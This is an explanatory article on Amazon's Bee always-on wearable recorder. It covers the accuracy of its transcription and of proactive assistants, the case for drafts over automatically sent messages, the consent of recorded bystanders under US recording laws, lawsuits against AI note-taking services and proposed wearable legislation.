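Researchers usually measure transcription by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose Tom says, "The rehearsal moves to Thursday at seven in the library." If the software writes "eleven" instead of "seven", it gets one of the ten words wrong, an error rate of 10%. Dropping the first "the" gives the same rate but wouldn't make anyone miss the rehearsal. A low error rate is therefore reassuring only if the errors don't cluster in names, numbers and dates. Names are a particular risk because many are rare and the rest of the sentence often gives no clue to them.

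In 2024 Microsoft ran NOTSOFAR-1, a research challenge on transcribing meetings from a distance. The recordings come from 30 rooms, and each meeting has four to eight people who interrupt and talk over each other. The scoring is stricter than an ordinary word error rate because a correctly heard word still counts as an error if the software assigns it to the wrong speaker. *The USTC-NERCSLIP Systems for the CHiME-8 NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (Niu et al., 2024) reports an error rate of about 23% with a single microphone and about 14% with several.

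Like the challenge systems, Bee has to follow several people at a distance, and its two microphones put it between the two conditions. Ruth wears Bee, so it should pick up her voice better than the challenge systems picked up anyone's. But the other people at the table may be as far from the microphones as the people in the challenge were, a sleeve can cover the microphones, and a restaurant is louder than a meeting room. Speech recognition has improved since 2024, though, and many of Bee's conversations involve only two people.

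The figures make it plausible that Siegler and Song both described Bee accurately, since the same device can do well with a family in a kitchen and badly at a restaurant table. The difference between speakers matters for Actions because Bee probably picks up Ruth's own promises fairly well, but the time and place often come from the other person.

### Deciding when to help

Even a perfect transcript doesn't tell an assistant whether its owner wants anything done. Several research groups have built systems that make this decision.

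ContextAgent (Yang, Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the system closest in purpose to Actions. It turns video and audio from wearable devices into a description of what is going on around the user, combines this with information about the user from earlier data, and predicts whether the user needs help. If so, it picks suitable tools and uses them. The researchers tested it on 1,000 sample situations from nine areas of daily life, with 20 tools available. ContextAgent was up to 8.5% more accurate than the alternatives at predicting whether help was needed, and up to 6.0% more accurate at using the tools.

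Those figures are improvements over other methods rather than success rates, so they don't show how often Bee's suggestions would be right. ContextAgent also uses a camera, which Bee lacks. If somebody points at a concert poster and says "let's go to that", a camera can supply the date. The test samples are also selected situations, so they can't reproduce a whole day, during most of which a person needs no help.

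*LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that works from conversation, as Bee does, but whispers hints to its user through an earpiece. It uses two language models. A small one follows the conversation and decides when to give a hint, and a larger one then writes it. The hint has to be short enough for the user to take in while listening to someone else. The researchers trained the system on partly artificial dialogues because few recordings exist of people receiving such hints. In user studies, people strongly preferred it to having no help and to an assistant that waited for a request.

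That is encouraging for proactive help in general, though people in a study know they are trying out an assistant and may be more patient with it than they would be after six months. The system also ran on Apple's M2 chip without a remote server, which Bee's founders once hoped to achieve.

Timing is harder for LlamaPIE than for Bee. A hint that comes ten seconds late is useless, so LlamaPIE's small model has to decide whether to give one before the rest of the conversation has happened. Bee can wait until the conversation ends. If Ruth says "let's meet on Friday" and Anna remembers five minutes later that she is away, an assistant that waits can drop the invitation. Bee's suggestions ought therefore to be more accurate, provided the software uses the whole conversation.

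*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful numbers, although its assistant monitors computer use instead of listening to a room. The researchers recorded what people did at their computers, such as typing, copying text and visiting websites, and used these records to generate a dataset of 6,790 events. At each point, the assistant could propose a task or stay quiet. A second model, trained on people's judgments, predicted whether the user would have accepted the task.

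The models noticed almost every chance to help, but they often offered help when people didn't want it. The best version found every case in which the user wanted help, but only about 50% of its proposals were acceptable. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, did slightly worse. It found 98% of the cases, and 48% of its proposals were acceptable.

Current models are much stronger and might do better. A computer also gives an assistant more accurate information than a microphone does, since copied text has no mishearings and it is clear who typed it. Song's day of mostly unhelpful to-dos in 2025 is consistent with this, though it was only one day.

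### Illustration: four steps that are each right 95% of the time

The numbers in this example are invented. To prepare an invitation, suppose Bee's software has to get four things right: who is speaking, which guest they mean, the date and the time. It gets each one right 95% of the time, and an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that all four are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

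so about 19 invitations in 100 contain at least one mistake. An invitation with six such details would be fully correct only 74% of the time. For 95% of the four-step invitations to be right, the software would have to get each step right almost 99% of the time.

In practice the errors wouldn't be independent. A passing bus could obscure both the guest's name and the time, causing two errors in one invitation. The share of correct invitations would be somewhere between 80%, if no invitation contained more than one error, and 95%, if every error fell in the same few invitations. So 81% is close to the pessimistic end.

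Later steps can also correct errors from earlier ones. If the transcript has "eleven" but the choir has met at seven every Thursday for a year, software that checks Ruth's calendar could detect the conflict. It would have to be careful about changing the time, because people most need a new invitation when the usual time has changed.

### Illustration: five promises among 200 remarks

In another invented example, Ruth's Bee captures 200 remarks in a day that might be commitments, and five of them are. The software catches 90% of the real commitments and wrongly flags 2% of the other remarks.

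Over ten days, the software catches 45 of 50 real commitments. It also mistakes 2% of the 1,950 other remarks, or 39, for commitments. Ruth therefore gets 84 suggestions, of which 39, or 46%, are mistaken. The software is right about nearly every remark, but the other remarks outnumber the commitments by 39 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces almost as many suggestions as the commitments do.

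| How the software performs | Real commitments caught in ten days | Missed | Wrong suggestions | Share of suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45 | 5 | 39 | 46% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 50 | 0 | 39 | 44% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 45 | 5 | About 10 | 18% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 35 | 15 | About 10 | 22% |

Catching every commitment barely changes the share of wrong suggestions, while flagging fewer ordinary remarks lowers it much more. The simplest way to flag fewer is to require stronger evidence before the software suggests anything, but then it will usually miss more real commitments, as in the last row. Unless Bee's engineers can make the software better at telling commitments from ordinary remarks, they have to choose between more unwanted suggestions and more missed commitments.

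How readily the app should offer help depends on how much time a wrong suggestion takes up. It can suggest quite a lot of to-dos, since a wrong one takes a second to dismiss, but it should be more selective about drafting emails because a wrong draft takes longer to read.

If the software turns every suggestion in the first row into an invitation, using the four steps described earlier, Ruth gets 84 invitations in ten days. Of these, 45 correspond to a real commitment, and about 37 of those have every detail right, so fewer than half of the 84 are ready to send.

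### Why a draft is safer than a sent email

If those 84 items are drafts, Ruth can put up with more than half of them being wrong, because the good ones could save her more time than the rest take. Rejecting the 39 she doesn't need would take six and a half minutes over ten days, at ten seconds each. If each of the 37 good ones saves her two minutes of typing, she gains more than an hour. Correcting the other eight may take about as long as writing them herself.

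The same errors do far more harm if the software sends everything immediately. In ten days, 39 messages go out about things Ruth never agreed to, and eight more have the wrong guest, date or time. Each one takes up somebody else's time as well as hers. She can't unsend an email, and canceling a calendar event usually sends the guests another message. One message to the wrong person could outweigh the benefit of all the typing saved, particularly if it quotes a private conversation.

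A short delay before sending would fall between the two. Gmail already lets people cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after they press "send". That helps someone who notices a typo, but not someone who doesn't know the assistant has written anything. An assistant that sent messages unprompted would need to wait much longer and tell its owner clearly what it was about to send.

Approval also works only if the owner reads the draft. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people, including pilots, who supervise automatic systems. They found that people busy with several tasks tend to check a system less carefully than they should. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice didn't prevent it.

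As a result, making the drafts more accurate may not reduce the number of mistakes that reach other people. While more than half of the drafts are wrong, Ruth knows she has to read them. If she misses 5% of the 47 bad ones, about two get through in ten days. Suppose an update then cuts the bad drafts to five, and Ruth comes to trust the software, starts approving drafts at a glance and misses half of the bad ones. The update saves her a lot of work, but about two bad drafts still get through.

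The app could make careful checking easier by showing the line of the transcript that led to the draft, so that Ruth sees at once whether she made a promise or only mentioned one. It could also highlight any detail the software guessed, such as a surname or which Friday she meant.

Ruth's approval is less likely to prevent an error she can't recognize, such as a misheard time when she has forgotten the real one. Her best option is to ask the recipient in the email to confirm the time.

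It also can't help with the five commitments the software missed, because there is no draft for her to read. Ruth would have caught some of those when she kept her own list. If she stops keeping a list because Bee usually records her promises, she may not find out that it missed one until somebody asks why she didn't follow through.

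## People who are recorded without having agreed

People recorded by someone else's Bee cannot reject a bad draft or delete the conversation, as the owner can, and they may not know that Bee captured it. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026), which GeekWire published on October 16, 2026, the day after Amazon launched the Frontier and the Eclipse, reports an objection from Jeff Williams. Williams is a former security engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and is now chief information security officer at Sigma360. He says the consent prompt and the indicator light reach the wearer, not the bystanders the device is recording. A bystander is anyone other than the wearer, including a friend across the table.

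Amazon replied by pointing to its safeguards, among them automatic shutoff and reminders for users to ask permission.

### The light, the timer and the reminder

The light can warn a bystander who sees it and knows what it means. BGR points out that it isn't immediately visible, especially on a wrist. A sleeve can cover it, and so can a phone lying face up on top of an Eclipse. Someone on the other end of a phone call can't see it. The light is still an improvement on 2025, when Bee showed no light during recording, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening*.

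Bee's automatic shutoff, meant for owners who forget to turn the device off, does little for bystanders. Amazon says owners can set it to work "if no sound is detected" for a while, so a bystander's own voice may keep the device on.

The reminder addresses consent most directly, but it too goes to the owner. Amazon says users of all Bee devices "are prompted to gain permission from call participants" each time a recording starts. "Call participants" normally means people on the phone, so it's unclear whether the prompt also appears before a conversation in person. The prompt presumably appears on the owner's phone, so an owner who presses the button while the phone is in a bag won't see it. Amazon doesn't say that Bee waits for an answer or checks whether the owner asked anyone.

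| Safeguard | Who notices it | When it works | In person | On a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator light | The wearer, and anyone who sees it and understands it | While Bee is on | Sometimes | Not for the person at the other end |
| Automatic shutoff | Probably nobody | After a period without sound | Only once people stop talking | Only once people stop talking |
| Reminder to ask | The owner | When capture starts | Unclear | Yes, if the owner acts on it |

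Williams is right about the reminder and mostly right about the light. In Amazon's defense, an ordinary phone can record a dinner with no light or reminder, and no device can ask for permission as politely as its owner can. But Amazon could notify more people than it does, for instance by having the owner's phone play a short spoken notice whenever Bee starts capturing. People who joined the conversation later would still miss it, and many owners would find it embarrassing.

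A stricter design would ignore anyone who hasn't agreed to be recorded. Limitless, the pendant maker that Meta later bought, announced a "consent mode" for new voices in 2024 but left it off by default. Irina Raicu, who directs Santa Clara University's internet ethics program, called that "a troubling signal about respect for privacy" in the university's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*. Bee's founders had similar plans. Sutin told Magid in 2025 that Bee used other people's speech as context for what the owner said, and that the company was working on a version that would ignore it.

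Both ideas have drawbacks. The software has to analyze a voice to tell whether the speaker has agreed, so it would process some data about people who refused. And if Bee dropped everyone else's words, Ruth's transcript would contain her promise to come but not the time and place Tom gave her.

### One person's consent or everyone's

Both federal and state laws govern recording in the United States. The federal Wiretap Act applies nationwide and generally allows a person to record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, note that one person's consent isn't enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong such as an invasion of privacy).

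Most states follow the federal approach, but about a dozen, including California and Amazon's home state of Washington, require everyone's consent. These stricter laws apply in addition to the federal one, so a recording can be legal under federal law but a crime in California.

California's main rule, section 632 of its penal code, covers "confidential" communications. A conversation qualifies if the circumstances reasonably suggest that somebody wants to keep it among the participants, unless they should expect someone to overhear or record them. According to the legislature's summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), a first offense can bring a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment or both. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Accessibility Is Not an Excuse to Forgo Privacy* (2023) adds that victims can sue the person who recorded them, which in Bee's case would be the wearer.

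Even a mundane conversation can lead to a privacy claim. In August 2025 Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, let a customer's suit proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI takes phone orders for restaurants. The customer had been ordering a pizza, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). The company argued that nobody expects privacy in such a call, and the judge disagreed.

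But people who sue have to explain what they were talking about. In a 2026 ruling on the note-taking service Otter.ai, another judge in the same district held that calling a conversation "private" or "sensitive" wasn't enough, according to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026).

### Dinner with three friends

Suppose Ruth, the choir leader, wears her Pioneer to dinner with Anna, Tom and Chris Boyle. She turns it on and doesn't mention it.

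US federal law almost certainly allows a Bee wearer to record a conversation they are part of. The wearer's own consent is enough, unless they are recording in order to commit a crime or tort, such as blackmailing another participant.

In California, whether Ruth needs her friends' consent depends on where they are eating. At Anna's house, the four of them can reasonably expect that nobody else is listening, so Ruth needs all three friends to agree. A restaurant is harder to judge. People can't expect much privacy at a crowded bar, but they can expect more at a quiet corner table. Friends who accept that a waiter may overhear a sentence or two haven't necessarily accepted a full transcript.

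Ruth can avoid the problem by asking, "I've got my note-taker on, is that all right?" California doesn't require written consent, and friends who hear the question and keep talking have probably agreed. If she relied on the green light alone, they could have agreed only if they had noticed it and knew what it meant. If Chris arrives half an hour late, she has to ask again.

If Ruth records her three friends without their consent, each could seek $5,000 under California law, or $15,000 in total if a court counted one violation per friend. Friends rarely sue each other over a recorded dinner conversation, so Ruth has more reason to worry about what they will think when Bee's summary appears in an email.

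If AI wearables become as common as phones, courts applying the expectation test may find it less reasonable to expect that nobody at a table is recording. Bystanders would then lose some legal protection because so many people had ignored their wishes. Magid, who enjoyed wearing Bee, already concluded in 2025 that speech in public settings "may not be as private" as people assume.

### The next table

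At the same restaurant, Bee also picks up two strangers discussing a divorce. Ruth isn't part of their conversation, so her consent doesn't count under either law. *Wearable Recording Devices at Work*, a legal guide, gives a similar example of an always-on device in an office that picks up people at nearby desks or in a hallway. Recording them may break federal law if they reasonably expected privacy. The penalty is up to five years in prison, and victims can claim $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is more.

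Ruth would have two defenses. If the strangers were talking loudly enough for her to follow without a device, they could hardly claim to expect privacy. Both laws also apply only to intentional acts, and she meant to capture her friends. The second defense may be weaker than it looks, because California's supreme court held in 1969 that a recording counts as intentional if the person knew to a substantial certainty that the equipment would pick up a confidential conversation. That standard might cover someone who wears Bee all day in an open office, but not someone who forgets to turn it off once.

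| | Dinner with three friends | Strangers at the next table |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Ruth's own consent is enough, unless she has a criminal or otherwise wrongful purpose | Ruth's consent doesn't count; capture may be illegal if it was intentional and the strangers reasonably expected privacy |
| California law | All three friends must agree if the conversation is confidential | The strangers must agree if their conversation is confidential and the capture was intentional |

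So under federal law, Ruth takes a greater risk with the strangers, whom she doesn't care about, than with her friends.

If Ruth leaves the Pioneer on the table while she takes a phone call outside, it goes on capturing the dinner conversation without her. Clifford Chance describes a similar case involving meeting software, in which an employer dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, in a remote meeting in February 2025. The note-taking service Fireflies.ai kept transcribing after she left the call and then sent her the transcript, in which one of her colleagues hoped for a "relatively strapping young man" as a replacement. Waninger sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. The people who stayed on the call plainly hadn't expected her to read what they said, though many would be glad that she did.

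### Whether deleting the audio helps

Bee deletes the audio and keeps the transcript, so Ruth might argue that she never recorded anybody. Apple made a similar argument about a watch feature that collects surrounding sound and passes it to an AI, stressing that the device only processes audio in real time. In *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, Lauren Weinstein (September 2026), who runs a long-standing privacy mailing list, doubted that argument because states that require everyone's consent usually prohibit eavesdropping as well as recording. Eavesdropping doesn't require a saved file.

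The wording of the laws supports Weinstein. Section 632 makes it a crime to use a device "to eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential conversation. The federal act covers using a device to acquire the contents of a conversation, and a transcript consists almost entirely of those contents. No court appears to have decided whether these laws apply to a wearable that deletes its audio, but Ruth would be unwise to rely on the deletion as a defense.

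Once the audio is deleted, nobody can play Tom's voice to his employer or use the recording to clone it. But if the software wrongly lists Tom as the speaker of something Chris said, Tom can't use the audio to prove the mistake. He may not even learn that the transcript exists.

### Lawsuits over AI note-takers

Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued Otter.ai in August 2025. He had no account with the company, but its software had taken notes in a Zoom meeting he joined that February, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. Levine (2026) explains in *Otter.ai Recording Privacy Class Action (2026 Update)* that the court combined his case with three others in October 2025. The plaintiffs say Otter recorded conversations without everyone's consent and used them to train its AI. Otter replied that it merely provides a service to the account holder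 or meeting host.

In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai go ahead. They rest on the federal Wiretap Act, California's privacy law and an Illinois law on biometric data, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that she also ruled that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

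Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge in the Otter case was deciding only whether the plaintiffs had made plausible allegations. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Otter kept and used their conversations for its own business. Clifford Chance therefore overstates the ruling when it writes that the court found Otter to be an eavesdropper.

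A July 2026 suit against the note-taking company Granola is closer to Bee's situation. Otter can send a visible bot into a meeting, whereas Granola's software takes sound directly from the customer's microphone and speakers. Bleicher and Landis report that, according to the complaint, Granola advertises this invisibility as a benefit. Granola offers notices for other participants, but customers have to turn them on. This is similar to Williams's complaint about Bee, since in both cases a bystander's chance of finding out about the recording depends on the customer.

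The Granola plaintiffs also try to avoid the federal one-person rule by arguing that the alleged violations of California's privacy law and other laws are themselves wrongs that cancel the customer's consent. If judges accept this, the federal rule would give much less protection to those who record in states such as California. But the argument is somewhat circular, because the exception they rely on concerns recordings made in order to commit some other wrong.

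Other lawsuits concern voice data. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. A woman named Cruz sued Fireflies.ai there in December 2025, a month after its assistant took notes in a meeting, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes a similar suit against Zoom in September 2026. BGR found that Bee's privacy notice allows it to collect "voice patterns", but the notice doesn't make clear whether Bee makes voiceprints of bystanders.

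The closest wearable case involves Meta's glasses. In October 2026 an owner sued in California, saying the glasses had recorded several of his conversations without the wake phrase "Hey Meta". He wants $5,000 per violation. Meta says it has resolved the issue, and no court had approved a class of plaintiffs by late November (Levine, 2026, *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*). A Bee owner couldn't make quite the same complaint, because Bee has no wake phrase.

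If a bystander sued Amazon over Bee, the outcome could depend heavily on which test the judge used. Some California judges ask whether the company used the conversation for its own purposes. In the pizza case, Judge Illston asked whether the company was capable of doing so. Amazon has a stronger defense than Otter under either test if its encryption works as designed, because it can't train AI on text it can't read. The shopping suggestions weaken that defense, because the bystander hasn't opted in to them.

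The bystander would also have to show some harm. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant because the plaintiffs couldn't identify any personal information it had accessed, though they have since filed a new complaint. A bystander who has never seen Ruth's transcript would have the same difficulty.

### Bans, warnings and a vetoed bill

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit, regulator's order, or school or workplace ban aimed specifically at Bee appears to be public. The nearest thing to an official notice is an entry in an incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Amazon Acquires Bee* (2025), lists the purchase as a privacy concern and says no direct harm had occurred. An AI wrote the summary, and the database carries a disclaimer that its contents aren't the OECD's official views.

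Employers have been more active. Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI note-takers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times. They can do this on a video call because the list of participants includes the bot's name, but it wouldn't show a wristband. Clifford Chance warns employers about staff who secretly use personal recorders shaped like tie clips or credit cards. The Eclipse is roughly the shape of a credit card. Siegler, who was delighted with Bee, couldn't decide whether every technology company would copy it or it would "be banned everywhere".

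California's Senate Bill 1130, by Eloise Gómez Reyes, came close to becoming law. It would have required any wearable recorder sold in the state from 2028 to have a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. It would also have made it a crime to record someone with such a device without explicit consent in parts of a business where people reasonably expect privacy. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned that people could otherwise be recorded or analyzed without knowing it. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 10.

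Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, two weeks before Amazon launched the new Bees. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he agreed invasive uses of wearables "demand a legislative response" but objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices and would duplicate existing law. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Amazon, had opposed the bill, as had the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. The institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* argues that the bill regulated a technology instead of a harm, since someone who did the same thing with a phone would not have violated it.

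The bill might have had less effect on Bee than its supporters hoped. It covered devices that people wear, which would include the Frontier but probably not a card stuck to a phone. It defined "capture" as storing sound or sending it to another person, and excluded temporary processing. Amazon could have argued that Bee only processes sound temporarily, but a prosecutor could have replied that Bee sends the sound to Amazon's servers and that a company can legally be a "person".

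Sataua reports that a 2026 Louisiana law requires people wearing smart glasses to tell those they are talking to when they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions. The law covers transcription, which the California bill does not, but it applies to glasses and so would not cover Ruth's wristband. In October, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require visible indicators and bar devices from using biometric data to identify anyone but the user.

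### How bystanders regard the devices

Most recent research is about camera glasses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked wearers and bystanders about six illustrated situations. Depending on the situation, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. They were most concerned about strangers recording in a gym or a hospital. Wearers tended to underestimate how much bystanders minded, particularly in social and commercial settings, and were less willing to inform and protect bystanders than bystanders wanted. Neither group thought an LED was adequate.

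The last result supports Williams, since a light is also Bee's main signal to people nearby. The percentages may not apply to Bee, because a camera in a gym captures bodies, which a microphone can't, while people may mind a microphone more during a private talk. People were also predicting what they would do in an imagined situation, and many who say they would object might keep quiet at a real dinner to avoid a scene.

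Deleting the audio doesn't reassure everyone. *WSCoach* (2025) describes an audio-only wearable that warns people when they use words they want to avoid. It discards the sound immediately and, unlike Bee, doesn't try to link speech to particular people. One participant, who knew how the device worked, was still uncomfortable wearing it around friends and family because it might process sensitive parts of their conversations.

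*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research, describes a possible compromise called speech-triggered recording. A sensor touching the wearer's body detects the vibration of their voice, and the device records only while they speak. On some measures of privacy and social fear, people preferred this to continuous recording, but they judged it from demonstrations, not daily use. It still picks up anyone who talks at the same time as the wearer. The survey also describes a two-week diary study of wearers' recording habits, which relied on the wearers' own accounts of bystanders. The study didn't measure how often bystanders noticed the device, which Amazon would need to know to show that its light works.

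### Bee as a memory aid

The best argument for Bee is that some people need it much more than Ruth does. Sutin told Magid that several people, including some who had had a stroke, had written to the company to say Bee helped with their memory problems. A summary could let someone who can't remember what a doctor said that morning live alone instead of needing a relative at every appointment. AI note-taking can also make meetings easier to follow for people with disabilities or those who speak another language, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026).

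There is little evidence that Bee itself helps people with memory loss. The letters went to the company, which had a product to sell, and people whom Bee didn't help had less reason to write. No published trial appears to have tested whether people with memory loss manage better with Bee. People with memory loss would also have more trouble than others spotting its mistakes.

California's bill would have exempted assistive devices that disabled people use for daily living. That exemption is reasonable, but disabled people could get most of the benefit of these devices without recording anyone secretly. A friend who knows that Ruth's father has had a stroke will probably agree to him wearing a Bee, and so will most doctors if he explains why he needs it. But he may forget to ask, so a signal that people nearby could recognize without his help would be useful to him as well as to them.
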